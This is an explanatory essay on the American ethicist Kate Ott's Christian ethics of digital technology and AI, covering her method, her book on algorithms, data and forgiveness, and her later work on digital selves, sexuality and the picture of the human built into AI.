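# Kate Ott's Christian ethics of digital technology and AI

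## How Kate Ott came to digital ethics, and her method

Kate Ott is an American Christian ethicist who writes about digital technology, sexuality and the moral lives of children. She teaches at Garrett-Evangelical Theological Seminary, a Methodist school near Chicago, and wrote *Christian Ethics for a Digital Society* (2019), an early book on the subject. Ott argues that Christians should learn how a technology works, name the values they share, and ask in each situation whether a particular use serves those values. Churches often respond to new technology with rules instead, such as limits on screen time. In later work, she applies her method to artificial intelligence.

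### From sexuality education to technology

Ott trained in the humanities and Christian ethics, not in computing. According to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2022), she studied English literature and gender studies at the University of Wisconsin, then earned a master's degree at Yale Divinity School in 2000 and a doctorate in Christian social ethics at Union Theological Seminary in New York in 2006. She ran a Methodist church's youth ministry from 2001 to 2005. For the next five years she was deputy director of the Religious Institute, a non-profit that works on sexual health and education in faith communities.

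She joined Drew Theological School in New Jersey as an assistant professor in 2011 and became an associate professor in 2017 and a full professor in 2021. Drew University's *Theo School Focus on Faculty with Kate Ott* (2021) describes her as the university's first "Everyday Ethics" professor, teaching students in all three of its schools. She moved to Garrett-Evangelical on July 1, 2022. According to its *Dr. Kate Ott Named Jerre and Mary Joy Stead Professor*, she took an endowed chair in Christian social ethics there and became director of the Stead Center for Ethics and Values.

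Ott gives her fullest account of how she turned to technology in a June 2019 interview with U.S. Catholic, *Do Catholics need a new code of ethics for the digital age?* She had never taken a class on digital ethics when she began to teach one. Her research on gender, healthy relationships and violence prevention, mostly among teenagers, kept leading her to questions about technology. She wanted to know whether blogs and Twitter were helping or hindering efforts for justice. She had a practical stake in the answer because she had co-edited the website and blog of a feminist religious-studies organisation since 2006. In November 2012 she gave a paper on whether such online work created an open community or a "cyberspace ivory tower", and three months later she spoke to parents at a Connecticut church under the title "Is There an App for That?"

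Congregations also pushed Ott toward digital ethics. In *Ethics for Child Thriving in a Digital Age*, a 2023 essay for her seminary's magazine, she recalls that adults and young people in the churches she visited had begun to ask how technology changed where they got information, how they met people and what they shared about themselves. These questions are more about relationships than machines, and her ethics has kept that emphasis.

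### What a Christian social ethicist does

Popular Christian morality mostly concerns individual conduct, such as lying, stealing or infidelity, while Christian social ethics starts from social conditions and injustice. In *Digital Spiritual Embodiment*, Ott (2022) traces her discipline to the Social Gospel, a Protestant movement that arose in response to the industrial revolution. Its followers turned from private belief and individual sin to "social sin", the wrongs that institutions and shared habits sustain, and they sought justice in this world as well as salvation in the next. On this view, communities and social systems are accountable, not only individuals. Ott asks whether a response that Christians developed for the industrial age will also work in a digital one.

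Ott's work teaching congregations to prevent sexual abuse, which she discusses in the U.S. Catholic interview, shows the outlook well. Many congregations believe they are safe once they have run background checks and kept convicted offenders out. Ott answers that many abusers have never been caught. A church that only removes known offenders can avoid the harder work of changing how it protects and educates people, and its members never have to ask what they contribute to the danger. Someone who thinks this way about abuse will not treat a teenager's phone use as only a matter of self-control.

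### The method, step by step

Ott begins by looking at what people do with a technology and what it does in their lives, then asks how it works. Next she asks what God requires each of us to do or be in the world, a question of faith that she also calls the overarching question of her 2019 book. She waits until then to judge whether a use of technology helps or hinders that calling, and whether to keep it, cut it back or change it. Changing it can include what she calls ethical hacking, the creative reworking of a technology's use or design for moral ends. Her account of the order of the first two steps varies. In the interview she says she looks first at what is happening socially, but later she calls learning about the technology "the first step".

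Ott calls that learning digital literacy. Besides knowing how to use digital technologies, it involves asking how they work, why their makers built them this way, how they shape behaviour and reactions, and what has changed in the past three years. The Publishers Weekly review of her book, *Christian Ethics for a Digital Society*, quotes her as including how "predictive analytics are promoted". Predictive analytics uses data about past behaviour to guess, and often to steer, what people will do next. The ethicist David Gushee compares the ordinary user to a visitor blundering around Paris without fluent French. In *Ethical hacks for managing our adolescent technologies*, Gushee (2019) takes Ott to hold that moral analysis of digital products is impossible without this literacy, and adds that even heavy users mostly lack it. Ott herself is more relaxed and does not want anyone to feel they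 must know everything before they act. In her 2023 essay, she admits that her own congregation had never discussed how algorithms work.

Her discussion of the video game Fortnite roughly follows the order of her method. In *Taking Children's Moral Lives Seriously*, Ott (2019) observes that children use such games to build communities and to meet people far away. She then turns to the game's design, which, unlike a box of cardboard and paint, already has values in it, because players survive by fighting others. She contrasts those values with a moral imagination concerned with surviving oppression and ending it, and suggests redefining "winning" as building a world that ends the oppression of others. A weakness of the example is that children can agree among themselves to play for a different goal, but the company still decides what the game rewards.

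### Against rules, and against ready-made theology

Ott has two complaints about what she calls the rule-based approach. Lists of dos and don'ts go out of date, and she writes from experience that chasing the next popular technology is "a losing battle". Rules about screen time are also "blunt instruments", because they ignore what the person is doing on the screen, so an hour's video call with a grandmother counts the same as an hour of scrolling. Ott's *Sex, Tech, and Faith* (2022) extends the first complaint to sexual ethics, where inherited rules have not kept up with dating apps, sexting or sex robots.

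Her alternative is a values-based approach, and the clearest example of it dates from 2003, before smartphones, when Ott and her partner ran an after-school programme in Bridgeport, Connecticut, for about 25 children aged five to twelve. The children complained of broken glass and drug paraphernalia where they wanted to play, so the adults challenged them to design a better town out of plywood, cardboard boxes and popsicle sticks. As Ott tells it, the children named the values that guided the design, including safety, cleanliness and hospitality, and used the same values to settle their quarrels. When Ott's 18-month-old daughter tried to help with the painting, no rule covered toddlers, so the children applied their values to the new problem and added a daycare centre to the town.

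The toddler case is easy because nobody in the room had an interest in keeping the toddler out. Shared values give less guidance when people disagree. Two families may both value honesty and love of neighbour and still differ over whether a twelve-year-old should have an Instagram account. Rules also help people act well when they are tired or tempted, which is harder to do with values alone. In the same article, Ott writes that creative response does not completely replace norms, duties and principles, and that Christians should not throw moral rules away. She objects to rules that shut down discernment before it starts. A family that works through her four steps and decides on "no phones after nine" is still following her method, provided it is willing to reconsider the rule when the phones or the children change.

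Ott also criticizes people who avoid rules but "overlay" a finished theology on technology to decide what is right or wrong. She says she tries to do the opposite, and she is open to the possibility that studying technology will change faith-based ethics itself. It is fair to doubt that anyone observes technology without prior commitments. Ott comes to it already asking which practices "cause or exacerbate social oppressions", and that concern affects what she notices. In the same U.S. Catholic interview, she also uses the Trinity, the Christian doctrine that God is three persons in one, to explain how a human being can be digital, spiritual and embodied at once. This looks much like laying doctrine over technology. Her claim is defensible if it means that prior commitments may guide how people examine technology but should not determine their conclusions in advance.

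### Three accounts of technology

Ott relies on a scheme from two Christian writers, Brad Kallenberg and John Dyer, to explain why ethics should look closely at technology as well as at what people do. They adapted the scheme from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. In *God and Gadgets* (2011), Kallenberg argues that technology is inherently social and moral, and that people who think only about its usefulness overlook its effects on their spiritual lives. Dyer, a technologist and theologian, wrote *From the Garden to the City* (2011).

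Ott summarises three stories that people tell about technology. In the first, technology is a tool that humans control. The second is about culture, and in it humans shape their world through the tools they use. In the third, people and technology are co-constitutive, meaning that each shapes what the other becomes and neither fully determines the result.

Dyer's own division is slightly different. ChurchMag, a website about churches and technology, summarised his chapter in 2011 as saying that humans shape the world with tools, the tools shape the humans, and all this shaping reaches the soul. The user already changes in Dyer's second story. His stock example, which Eric Eekhoff retells in a review for the site Mere Orthodoxy, is a shovel. It makes a hole in the ground and also gives the digger calloused hands, wider shoulders and an aching back. Dyer then asks why anyone is digging. He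 treats the stories as layers of a single event, while Ott treats them more like competing views, of which the third is the most adequate.

She prefers it partly because it fits ordinary experience. She writes that wearing a watch turns her into "a human time-teller". Clocks and light bulbs changed how people understood day and night, and therefore how they worked and worshipped. An online calendar, like a paper diary, stores memories outside the head, but it also sends its owner reminders over a network. These examples show that tools change habits, but not by how much, and they don't support Ott's stronger claim that digital technology changes synapses and "compels affect".

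Her other reason is moral. If technology were only a tool, every harm would trace back to a bad user, and rules for users would be enough. Ott holds that no technology is neutral and that digital life makes new kinds of violence and liberation possible. She cites Bana Alabed, a Syrian child who used a Twitter account to show the world the siege of Aleppo, taking on a role that had belonged to journalists. If technology dictated behaviour, ethics would be pointless. Under co-constitution, users remain responsible, and the design is also open to moral criticism. The weak point is the word "we" in Ott's claim that we shape our technologies and they shape us, because a few companies do most of the work of shaping the technologies that in turn shape billions of users.

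### The argument about unplugging

Ott illustrates her method with the advice, common among Christians, to "unplug". She notes that even the pope had urged families to spend less time with technology and more with one another and with God. In the U.S. Catholic interview she replies that this advice ignores how far digital technology has already rearranged life. She could not do her job offline. Children have largely lost the free time in which they once met in person, because adults shuttle them from one organised activity to the next, so they now meet online. A child who unplugs loses touch with people. Ott tells parents to picture the 50 or 60 friends on the other side of the connection instead of a "social network". She says these friendships may look different but are still relationships, and that calling them fake no longer fits people's experience.

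Ott answers the charge that life online is lonely with a remark from a parent, who felt close to distant family over the internet but could sit in church among 200 people and feel completely disconnected. She concludes that neither setting cures loneliness and that "the problem isn't the technology itself."

This argument works against one version of the case for unplugging. If the complaint is that screens replace real companionship with an imitation, the reality of online ties defeats it, and a parent who confiscates a phone ought to know that those ties go with it. But many people who want to unplug object instead that companies design their platforms to hold attention for longer than users would choose. That can be true even if every friend on the platform is real, and real friends may make it worse, because a message from someone who matters is harder to ignore than one from a stranger.

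In her 2023 essay, Ott asks whether churches have ever discussed "how designers use behavioral psychology to keep us online". Given that question, her remark that the technology is not the problem sounds like the tool account she rejects. More charitably, she may have meant that technology is not the *only* cause of loneliness. That is surely right, but it doesn't address the worry about attention.

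Co-constitution does not count against unplugging as such, either. Dyer, from whom she takes the idea, draws a practical rule from it. Eekhoff reports that Dyer and his wife use neither phone nor computer between coming home from work and putting the children to bed, so that they can be fully present to them. Ott's method also allows for this, since drawing back is one of the outcomes she names. Her argument rules out blanket withdrawal by one person whose friends all stay online. If ten families in a congregation put their phones away on the same evening and let the children play freely in the church hall, the drawback she describes mostly disappears, and some of the lost free space comes back.

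Eekhoff was still not satisfied with Dyer's evening rule. He pointed out that nobody feels the need to unplug the refrigerator for an hour or two every day, and asked why people should have to refrain from using computers. One answer is that a company that sells advertising earns more the longer people stay on its service, while a refrigerator's maker earns nothing when the owner opens the door more often. A reply to this point has to come from Ott's analysis of data and algorithms, because her defence of online friendship does not address it.

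## Algorithms, data and forgiveness in "Christian Ethics for a Digital Society"

Ott wanted *Christian Ethics for a Digital Society* to outlast the technologies it discusses. She told *U.S. Catholic* that readers should be able to repeat her process, whatever technology a chapter covers. The book has five chapters, on difference, the self, forgiveness, the environment and hacking. Each ends with an excursus, a short essay on a related question.

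### Babel and the personalised feed

The first chapter, "Programming for Difference", opens with the Tower of Babel. In Genesis, people who share one language start to build a city and a tower reaching to heaven, and God stops them by confusing their speech and scattering them. Gushee explains that Ott sees technology companies constructing a shared digital language, as at Babel, while also using personalised algorithms to build each user a separate online world designed to please them and sell to them. Publishers Weekly describes her theme as "a false sense of social unity".

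Companies use predictive analytics to separate users. A company records what each person clicks, buys, watches and skips. Its software compares that record with those of other users, estimates which items the person is most likely to choose, and shows those first. It then adds the person's response to the record and uses it to adjust the next estimate.

An invented example may help. Maria and Tom belong to the same church, and both type "refugees in our town" into the same site. Maria has been reading about families who sponsor refugees, so she gets a volunteer form and a story about a new bakery. Tom has watched several videos about crime, so he gets another one, with an advert for door locks. Each clicks the first result, and the software counts both clicks as successes. On Sunday, Maria and Tom both believe that they have looked into the matter. (Search engines usually personalise less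 than this, and social media feeds often more.)

Ott considers this a large change in what computers are for. They began as tools for calculating and communicating, and now they push information at people who may not have asked for it. According to Gushee, she also objects that sites like Facebook give users whatever they have shown they want, even when it reinforces their racism, sexism or xenophobia. Users contribute to this, because the software learned from their clicks. But a click is weak evidence of what someone wants, since Tom, for example, may have watched the crime videos because they frightened him.

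Algorithms can also do harm in ways other than personalisation. In her later article on digital embodiment, Ott cites a Google search for "black girls" that returned racist pornography, which would have been a problem even if everyone had seen the same results. Google has since removed them.

The Babel story fits the shared language better than it fits the separate feeds. In Genesis the scattering ends the building project, but online the builders make money from the separation. A thousand different feeds are also not the diversity that Ott wants Christians to value, because Maria and Tom never see each other's pages and neither has to respond to the difference.

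An essay from AI and Faith notes that many readers of the same story, including the French thinker Jacques Ellul, see God's interruption of the tower as a rebuke to technological progress. Ott could hardly agree, because she wants Christians to help shape technology. She criticizes what the builders are making but leaves open the possibility of building something better.

### The self as data, and who is watching

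Chapter 2, "Networked Selves", adds to the usual Christian picture of a person as body and spirit. In Gushee's summary, the self is now also "datafied", and people are both connected and isolated online. In the U.S. Catholic interview, Ott says every online persona is partial. She is @Kates_Take on her blog, Professor Ott in the classroom and Mom at home, and none of these is false. She recalls that anonymity on the early internet let LGBTQ people and friendless teenagers explore who they were. Facebook then required real names and tied people's online identities to their offline ones.

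Although she does not say so in the interview, her examples suggest that a company that holds all of a person's records under one name can reconnect roles the person keeps apart for good reasons. The teenager who asks a question under a nickname may not want the answer to affect the adverts on the family computer.

Chapter 3, "Moral Functions Beyond the Delete Key", discusses surveillance. Ott uses the word for the way companies collect people's data, combine it and make money from it. She also uses it for the way friends, marketers and enemies watch one another with Facebook's help, for purposes that Gushee says range "from friendship to sales to destruction". The panopticon in the title of the chapter's excursus, "God as Panopticon or Prisoner", is a prison design in which one guard can watch every inmate without being seen.

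The two practices need different remedies. When a company stores purchase histories, the useful questions are what data it may collect and how long it may keep them. Forgiveness does not apply, because the company does not resent anyone for what they bought. Ott's account of forgiveness is about cases like a classmate digging up an old photograph, where the person in it faces other people's judgement.

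### Forgiveness when the record remains

One section of the chapter, "Ctrl+Z: To Forget or to Forgive?", is named after the keyboard command that undoes a mistake. By Gushee's account, online posts that people try to bury seem to live forever, often with harmful effects, and Ott wonders how sin and *metanoia* can work under those conditions. *Metanoia* is the New Testament Greek word for repentance, a change of mind and life.

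Ott argues that forgiveness has to work while everyone still remembers the offence. "Forgiveness requires ongoing accountability," she says in the interview, adding that Jesus does not tell people who are sorry to go and do as they like. She is equally opposed to responding to an old offence with public outrage and trying to erase the wrongdoer, because this gives him no reason to change and lets everyone else pretend that the problem was his alone.

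Some theologians still argue for forgetting. *The Liberating Christian Message in the Age of Digitalisation* (2022) argues that real freedom includes the chance of a new beginning, which permanent storage threatens, and that forgiveness must therefore be "willing to forget". European law offers a compromise. Under the "right to be forgotten", a search engine may have to stop showing certain results for a person's name, although anyone who searches more precisely can still find them. This would suit a teenager's stupid post better than a governor's conduct, which voters have a reason to know about.

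Ott's main example in the interview is Ralph Northam, then governor of Virginia. In 2019 a photograph from his 1984 medical school yearbook appeared online, showing one person in blackface and another in a Ku Klux Klan costume. The photograph had already survived in print for 35 years, and the internet's main role was to spread it in an afternoon.

Ott proposes "some sort of social contract" in which people of the same public stature as Northam would say that he did wrong. He would then have a year to meet a set of goals for working against white supremacy through government. He would stay in office if he met them, and otherwise the legislature would impeach him. The Ethics Centre's *We already know how to cancel* has a secular version, a pathway to redemption that becomes "a script that we can all apply".

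Northam apologised for being in the photograph, then denied the next day that he was in it. He promised to spend the rest of his term on racial equity, signed the abolition of Virginia's death penalty in 2021 and left office on schedule in 2022. His critics and defenders can both find support in that record, partly because nobody had set the goals in advance. Ott's contract would have helped by setting them. Her penalty of impeachment is less realistic, since legislatures impeach governors for misconduct in office and would struggle to do so over missed targets.

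Ott also discusses a harder case, that of Ray Rice, an American football player arrested in 2014 for assaulting his fiancée. She says he did everything the public, the league and even Oprah Winfrey asked of him, and still never played another game. She asks why anyone would "do all the work to try to change" if they lose everything either way.

This argument from incentives is hard to reconcile with *metanoia*. Someone who repents to get his job back may not have changed his mind. Ott could reply that few people change from pure motives and that a community should at least not punish the attempt. But she treats forgiveness and reinstatement as nearly the same. People can forgive a man and still not want him back in a role that makes him a hero to children. Rice was also a 27-year-old running back coming off a poor season, so teams may have passed him over for ordinary football reasons.

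### Those who were harmed

Ott supports a second chance only as long as "current and immediate harm is not being done". This condition protects people from further injury but gives those already injured no part in the process. In the Northam plan, public figures issue condemnations, the governor works toward goals, and the legislature judges whether he has met them. Black Virginians have no stated role in setting the goals or judging his progress. In her remarks on Rice, Ott mentions the woman he hit only as the object of the assault.

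Jewish teaching on repentance focuses more on the injured person. Sefaria's *Social Media and Teshuva* includes a 2017 piece by Rabbi Keara Stein on sins that leave a record. Like Ott, she expects the memory to last, and she says the wrongdoer must acknowledge the record, repair the damage and ask the injured person for forgiveness. The collection also includes an older ruling that a victim of slander need not forgive, which seems apt for the internet, where a retraction rarely reaches everyone who read the lie.

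It is also unclear what the public can forgive. A writer in Christianity Today wonders what penalty a stranger could rightfully give up, and suggests it may be only the stranger's own animosity. On that view, Ott's audience can stop hating Northam or Rice but cannot forgive them on anyone else's behalf.

Real Life's *To Forgive* retells the best-known case of this kind. A dying Nazi officer asked Simon Wiesenthal, a Jewish prisoner, for forgiveness, and Wiesenthal left the room without a word. He later asked other thinkers whether he had done right. Desmond Tutu wrote that without forgiveness there is no future. The novelist Cynthia Ozick wrote that forgiveness has a mild face, "but how stony to the slaughtered". Ott's view is closer to Tutu's, and she does not address Ozick's worry in the interview.

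Giving the injured more say would not always mean harsher treatment. Rice's fiancée had married him by the time the video of the assault came out, and she publicly attacked both its release and the loss of his career. Outsiders might reasonably worry about a wife who defends a violent husband, but a theory of forgiveness that takes her seriously has to address both her wishes and that worry, and Ott's discussion of incentives addresses neither.

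Ott is more convincing about the people who condemn. She remarks that if she can say only that Northam should not be governor, she never has to ask how she contributes to racism herself. Peisker (2025), a Protestant theologian in Mainz, proposes a criticism of public shaming on social media based on the Protestant doctrine of sin. She finds limited benefit in the more familiar theological approach, which separates the person from the deed. Both writers treat sin as a reason to examine the shaming as well as the offence.

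### What devices cost

The fourth chapter, "Creation Connectivity", moves from data to the physical things that hold it. According to Gushee, Ott traces where the materials in smartphones come from, how the devices affect the environment while in use, and where they end up after they quickly become obsolete. The excursus is called "Digital Clouds and Dirt-Filled Devices", a useful reminder that the "cloud" consists of warehouses full of machines.

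Gushee was struck by the servers that companies had placed on the ocean floor, apparently without studying the effect on marine life. Microsoft sank a test data centre off Orkney in 2018 and raised it two years later, but nearly all servers are on land, where they use electricity and often water for cooling.

Ott responds with "cocreative responsibility", the idea that people share in God's continuing work of creation and answer for what they make. For a phone's owner, the implications are fairly clear, such as keeping the phone for longer. The idea is harder to apply to servers, because someone who stores photographs online usually cannot tell which data centre holds them or what powers it. A church can at least ask its suppliers about this when it buys equipment.

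### Ethical hacking

Ott uses "ethical hacking" more broadly than people in computing, who usually mean breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. *Prospects and Perils* (Ott, 2025), a set of slides for a talk to clergy, repeats the book's definition of hacking as "a socio-moral process" that moves people from being consumers of technology to its creators, citizens or mediators. The process takes imagination and draws on every part of digital literacy, though not always at the same time.

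Ott's biblical model is Isaiah's vision of nations beating their swords into plowshares, keeping the metal but changing its purpose. The final chapter, "Ethical Hacking and Hacking Ethics", applies this image to technology, and its title implies that ethics will need reworking too.

*Taking Children's Moral Lives Seriously* gives examples close to this idea. Students who survived the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, used their online following to press companies that supported gun makers and sellers, and organised a national march. Bana Alabed, a Syrian girl, tweeted from Aleppo although a rule meant to protect children made her too young to hold a Twitter account legally. Ott also mentions child hackers who show security conferences how easily they can break into toys and company networks. She grants that children can use the same skills for harm.

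An ordinary user can start hacking in this sense with small changes. Maria could search for the view she never gets shown, or turn off the recommendations. Ott says in the interview that everyone already makes such tweaks, and she wants families and congregations to talk about them so that the effort becomes "more concerted". A congregation could quickly see predictive analytics at work by comparing the results its members get when they search for the same thing. It could also agree on limits. At an event where Ott spoke about "Christian hacking", another speaker, Douglass, described a home with no screen time during the week, according to the student newspaper The Falcon. Douglass said the rule came from the family's values, including concern for their children's brain development.

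Designers can do much more, and the book's call to program for difference applies most directly to them. They could show users why an item appeared, let them switch off personalisation, or measure success by something other than time on the site. But these changes may cost an employer money, and moral imagination does not settle whether the designer or the employer prevails when they disagree.

The plowshare image is weak here because a smith owns the sword he reworks, unlike the users of a platform. The Parkland students and Alabed used Twitter for good ends but didn't change its design, and its owners could have changed the rules or closed the users' accounts at any time. Most of Ott's examples likewise show that people can use a platform well without controlling it, which is encouraging, but they don't show how users could change the platform itself.

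### How reviewers received the book

Gushee called the book excellent and thought every Christian trying to live in the digital world should read it. He described its framework as a mix of older, Catholic-inflected ethical categories and newer feminist and liberationist ones. He came closest to a complaint in saying that the book, though under 200 pages, is "not a fast read". Publishers Weekly found its case for digital literacy cogent but expected a narrower audience of "Christian technology enthusiasts". Jones (2020) published a two-page review, *Book Review*, in the *Journal of Moral Theology*.

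The paperback's publicity quotes Kathryn Reklis of Fordham University, who called the book "improvisational" in the best sense and contrasted it with theological hand-wringing. Kristina Knight, who read it for a directed study, wrote on Goodreads in 2025 that it was "a bit dense and sometimes redundant", though she found its insights very helpful. A student at the event The Falcon covered thought the topic relevant but a bit "cliche". Neither Gushee nor Publishers Weekly pressed Ott on harder questions, such as what injured people are owed or how much power a user has against a platform's owner.

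### Before generative AI

The book is dated 2019 but came out in December 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The algorithms it discusses mostly collect, sort, rank and recommend things that people have made, whereas generative AI produces new text, images and sound. Ott wrote in 2023 that when congregations first brought her their questions, over a decade earlier, nobody could have predicted how common AI would become. The October 2023 paperback kept the same five chapters.

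Much of the analysis still applies. Ott's 2025 slides list bias, privacy and environmental impact among the concerns about AI, and the book had already dealt with all three. Her Babel argument applies even more strongly to chatbots. Other people could look up and dispute the pages Maria and Tom saw, but a chatbot can write each of them an answer that no one else will read.

Other parts need more work. The slides mention chatbots for pastoral care, and a person in distress may tell one things that no search history would contain. Hacking has become easier in one respect, because people who cannot program can now ask an AI system to build a tool. But it has become harder to understand how the system works, since even its developers cannot fully explain how it reaches a given answer.

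In her account of forgiveness, Ott assumes that the record is true and that the person in it has something to repent of. But anyone can now make a convincing fake photograph of a governor in blackface, and an innocent person cannot show *metanoia* for something that never happened. Convincing fakes also let a guilty person claim that a real photograph is fake. A community has to find out what happened before it can decide on a year of accountability, and the book's practices of repentance offer little help with that.

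## What counts as human: digital selves, sexuality and AI, 2019 to 2024

In *Christian Ethics for a Digital Society*, Ott described a self that consists partly of data. From 2019 to 2024 she worked on the more basic question of who counts as human. In two journal articles, a book and a short essay, she argues that Western Christians inherited a narrow picture of the human being and that engineers have since built it into their machines.

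### Digital, spiritual and embodied

Ott wrote *Digital Spiritual Embodiment* in 2019, though the journal issue is dated 2022. It is a work of theological anthropology, the branch of theology concerned with what a human being is. Because Ott thinks people and their technologies help make each other what they are, she adds a digital element to the usual body and spirit and calls human beings "digitally embodied spirits". She concedes that the phrase may be redundant, because people have always been technological, through language, farming and building. But an avatar or a profile lets one person appear in many places at once, and she wonders whether those appearances carry the image of God as her body does. She seems to think they do, provided that no digital self exists apart from "flesh and blood".

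Ott compares this threefold person with the Trinity. In the U.S. Catholic interview, she also argues that online relationships should be like those among God, Jesus and the Holy Spirit, who are equal and serve one another. In her view, people should not erase themselves to please an audience, or pose as flawless people whom others cannot affect. In the article, she also cites the journalist Virginia Heffernan, who was learning to use "they" for someone called Melissa and saw in the pronoun something like the way the Trinity is many in one.

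The analogy with the Trinity is loose, because the doctrine describes three equal persons who share one divine nature, while Ott's three elements belong to a single person. Her elements are also unequal, since a body can live without a phone but an online profile needs somebody to make it. Augustine compared the Trinity to memory, understanding and will in one mind, and he warned his readers how far the comparison fell short. Ott's moral lesson is sounder than the analogy because it doesn't depend on how many elements a person has.

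Ott takes the more important part of her argument from two theologians. Ivone Gebara, a Brazilian ecofeminist, holds that relatedness is more basic than individuality or freedom. On this view, our ties to other people, animals and the earth come before our existence as separate individuals. Ott sees a likeness to digital networks and extends Gebara's idea to them. Gebara also thinks of salvation as "a little oasis" in a hard life, such as a piece of music or a novel, and Ott adds the example of a text message that makes someone smile.

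Relatedness alone does not distinguish good ties from bad ones. A stalker is related to his victim, and a data broker is related to the people whose records he sells. M. Shawn Copeland, an American theologian in the womanist tradition, which starts from the experience of Black women, fills this gap. She begins with people who have suffered oppression, and stresses that Jesus lived under an empire in a body of a particular race, sex and culture. She points out that European philosophers were celebrating the free, rational individual while Europeans were enslaving and colonising others. An account of what a human being is should therefore start with the people whom the powerful treated as less than human.

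Ott's digital example is the racist results of searching for "black girls", which the scholar Safiya Noble documented in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018). Search engines rank pages partly by what other people link to and click on, so a Black girl who searched for those words got results that strangers' habits had helped produce. Gebara's idea explains how those strangers could affect her, and Copeland's explains why her view of the results should come first. Ott asks in whose body Christians recognise Christ's suffering when this happens. She has in mind Matthew 25, where Jesus tells his followers that whatever they did for the hungry, the sick and the imprisoned, they did for him.

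### Sex, robots and the image of God

In *Sex, Tech, and Faith*, Ott applies this view of the person to sexuality. Her central idea is "erotic attunement", a term from the Catholic ethicist Cristina Traina. It means noticing and adjusting to one's own feelings, needs and desires and those of one's partner. White (2023) explains in *A tech-savvy Christian sexual ethic* that Ott's values here include mutual joy and nonviolence, and that attunement neither bans particular acts nor permits everything.

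Ott applies her ethics to the case of Danielle, an invented office manager in her thirties who watches free pornography on her phone after work. Danielle learned in church as a girl that women are temptresses, and she is shy about her body. She looks for videos of women built like her and feels better for seeing them. Ott does not condemn her, and says that finding someone attractive need not turn that person into an object if the viewer sees the image of God in them and values them as a whole person. Ott asks whether Danielle is learning about her own desires or consuming the videos without a thought for the people in them.

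Ott describes Danielle dismissing several videos after a second or two, which is hard to reconcile with attunement to the performers. A free site also gives Danielle little way of knowing whether they consented or were paid. Ott does ask how companies produce pornography, and a viewer who paid a company with decent practices could answer that question better. But the values mostly leave someone in Danielle's position with a question she cannot answer, and a rule against free sites might serve her better.

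The later chapters move from images of people to simulations of them. In a 2023 review for the website Reading Religion, Rick Pidcock reports that Ott treats virtual reality as an alternative experience, not an escape, and thinks people could use it to explore their sexual orientation or gender. Her chapter on sex robots takes its title, "According to Our Likeness", from the creation story in Genesis, in which God makes humans in God's likeness. Ott thinks of humans as co-creators with God, and she considers what it means for them to make robots in their own likeness. She thinks a robot companion could benefit some people's sexual health. She also sees that makers have power over what they make, and she discusses the resulting questions of control and consciousness.

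Erotic attunement requires adjusting to someone else's desires, so robots are a difficult case. If a robot has no desires, or only those its manufacturer chose to please the buyer, its owner practices receiving attention but not giving it. A designer could program the robot to refuse sometimes, but that may hurt sales. The word "likeness" is also a problem, because a company that sells only young, slim, compliant female bodies has decided which humans are worth copying.

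Reviewers mostly liked *Sex, Tech & Faith*. White praised its patience and its realism about what Christians already do online. Pidcock called it "bold and beautiful" but found it short, and he doubted that traditional Christians would receive it well. He was probably right, since readers who believe that sex belongs only in marriage will reject the book's premise. According to the abstract of Farris's (2023) review in a theological journal, Ott assumes that technology is "ethically neutral", but she repeatedly denies this and opens her first chapter with the ways technology shapes its users. The misreading is understandable, because an author who refuses to condemn a whole category of technology can seem to think it is harmless.

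### Cyborgs and purity

In *Purifying Dirty Computers*, Ott (2024) argues against the idea that people must become pure before they count as human. She borrows the cyborg, a mixture of organism and machine, from the feminist theorist Donna Haraway, who used it to challenge stories of a lost original innocence. Ott's main example is *Dirty Computer* (2018), a film the singer Janelle Monáe made to accompany an album. In the film, the authorities call people who look different or disobey "dirty computers". They take Jane, a Black woman with a female and a male lover, to a gleaming white facility, where workers use a gas to delete her memories. They rename her after Mary, but she escapes and frees her lovers. Ott reads the cleaning as a corrupt baptism, in which Jane can join the community only by giving up her history and desires.

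Ott hopes virtual reality might help people feel what it is like to be someone else. She cites a 2020 experiment in which participants saw a body of another sex from a first-person view, while researchers touched their real bodies out of sight. The participants' sense of their own gender became more fluid, and they held fewer stereotyped beliefs about their own personalities. The experiment is evidence about how people perceive themselves, but it is much weaker evidence about oppression, because participants can end the experience by removing the headset, while Jane cannot change her skin. Ott herself warns against "a pornography of marginalization".

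### The picture of the human inside AI

Ott's most direct statement about AI is a short essay from 2023, *AI & the Historical Intractability of Human*. It appeared that summer in *Thinking Tools on AI, Religion & Culture*, for which Campbell and Cheong (2023) collected essays by women scholars because they thought white men with alarming predictions were dominating the public debate. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google, and company leaders had signed a one-sentence warning about human extinction. Ott writes that the most pressing ethical concern about AI is instead "the historical intractability of the dominant definition of human", meaning that an old and exclusive picture of the human is still in use and very hard to change. She argues that this concern is real, but she doesn't show that it is the most pressing, because she never compares it with extinction or any other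 concern.

Her argument starts with colonial history. She writes that as European Christians conquered other peoples, their leaders sorted everyone by sex and race to decide who counted as human and, later, as a citizen. They pictured God as a white man who sees everything and rewards reason, independence and wealth. They also applied God's command to subdue nature to people they considered animal-like. "Human" came to mean someone white, male, educated, landowning, independent and Christian. This is the normative human, an ideal that Ott thinks few people, if any, achieve.

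Ott cites the slogans "women's rights are human rights" and "Black lives matter" as evidence that the ideal survives, since nobody would need to say either if everyone already agreed. She had made a related point in her article on digital selves, quoting the scholar Rita Gross, who noted that women who ask for the rights men enjoy accept men's lives as the standard. Ott adds in the essay that human rights that start from a male body do not easily extend to pregnancy and reproductive health.

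She then says that this ideal affects AI on three levels, which she calls information, formation and transformation.

Information covers the data that AI systems learn from. Ott lists biased results in criminal sentencing, border security, neighbourhood surveillance, medical diagnosis and speech recognition. As an invented example, suppose police patrol one district twice as heavily as another with the same amount of crime. They record more arrests in the first district, a program trained on those records predicts more crime there, and commanders who trust the program send more patrols. This can happen without anyone being prejudiced, which fits Ott's belief that most designers intend no bias.

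She connects such failures to the normative human by arguing that designers have assumed a rational, independent learner who takes in facts the way a bank takes deposits. She calls that indoctrination, and says real learning also requires practice, emotion, criticism and a sense of context. The police example suggests that this assumption is at most part of the cause, since uneven records are enough to produce the bias. Her proposal for more varied teams of programmers could still help, because someone from the heavily patrolled district might notice the problem. She also mentions affective computing, software that tries to detect or respond to emotion, but that could make matters worse. A program that infers feelings from faces needs a standard for what anger looks like, and it would again misjudge people whose faces don't fit that standard.

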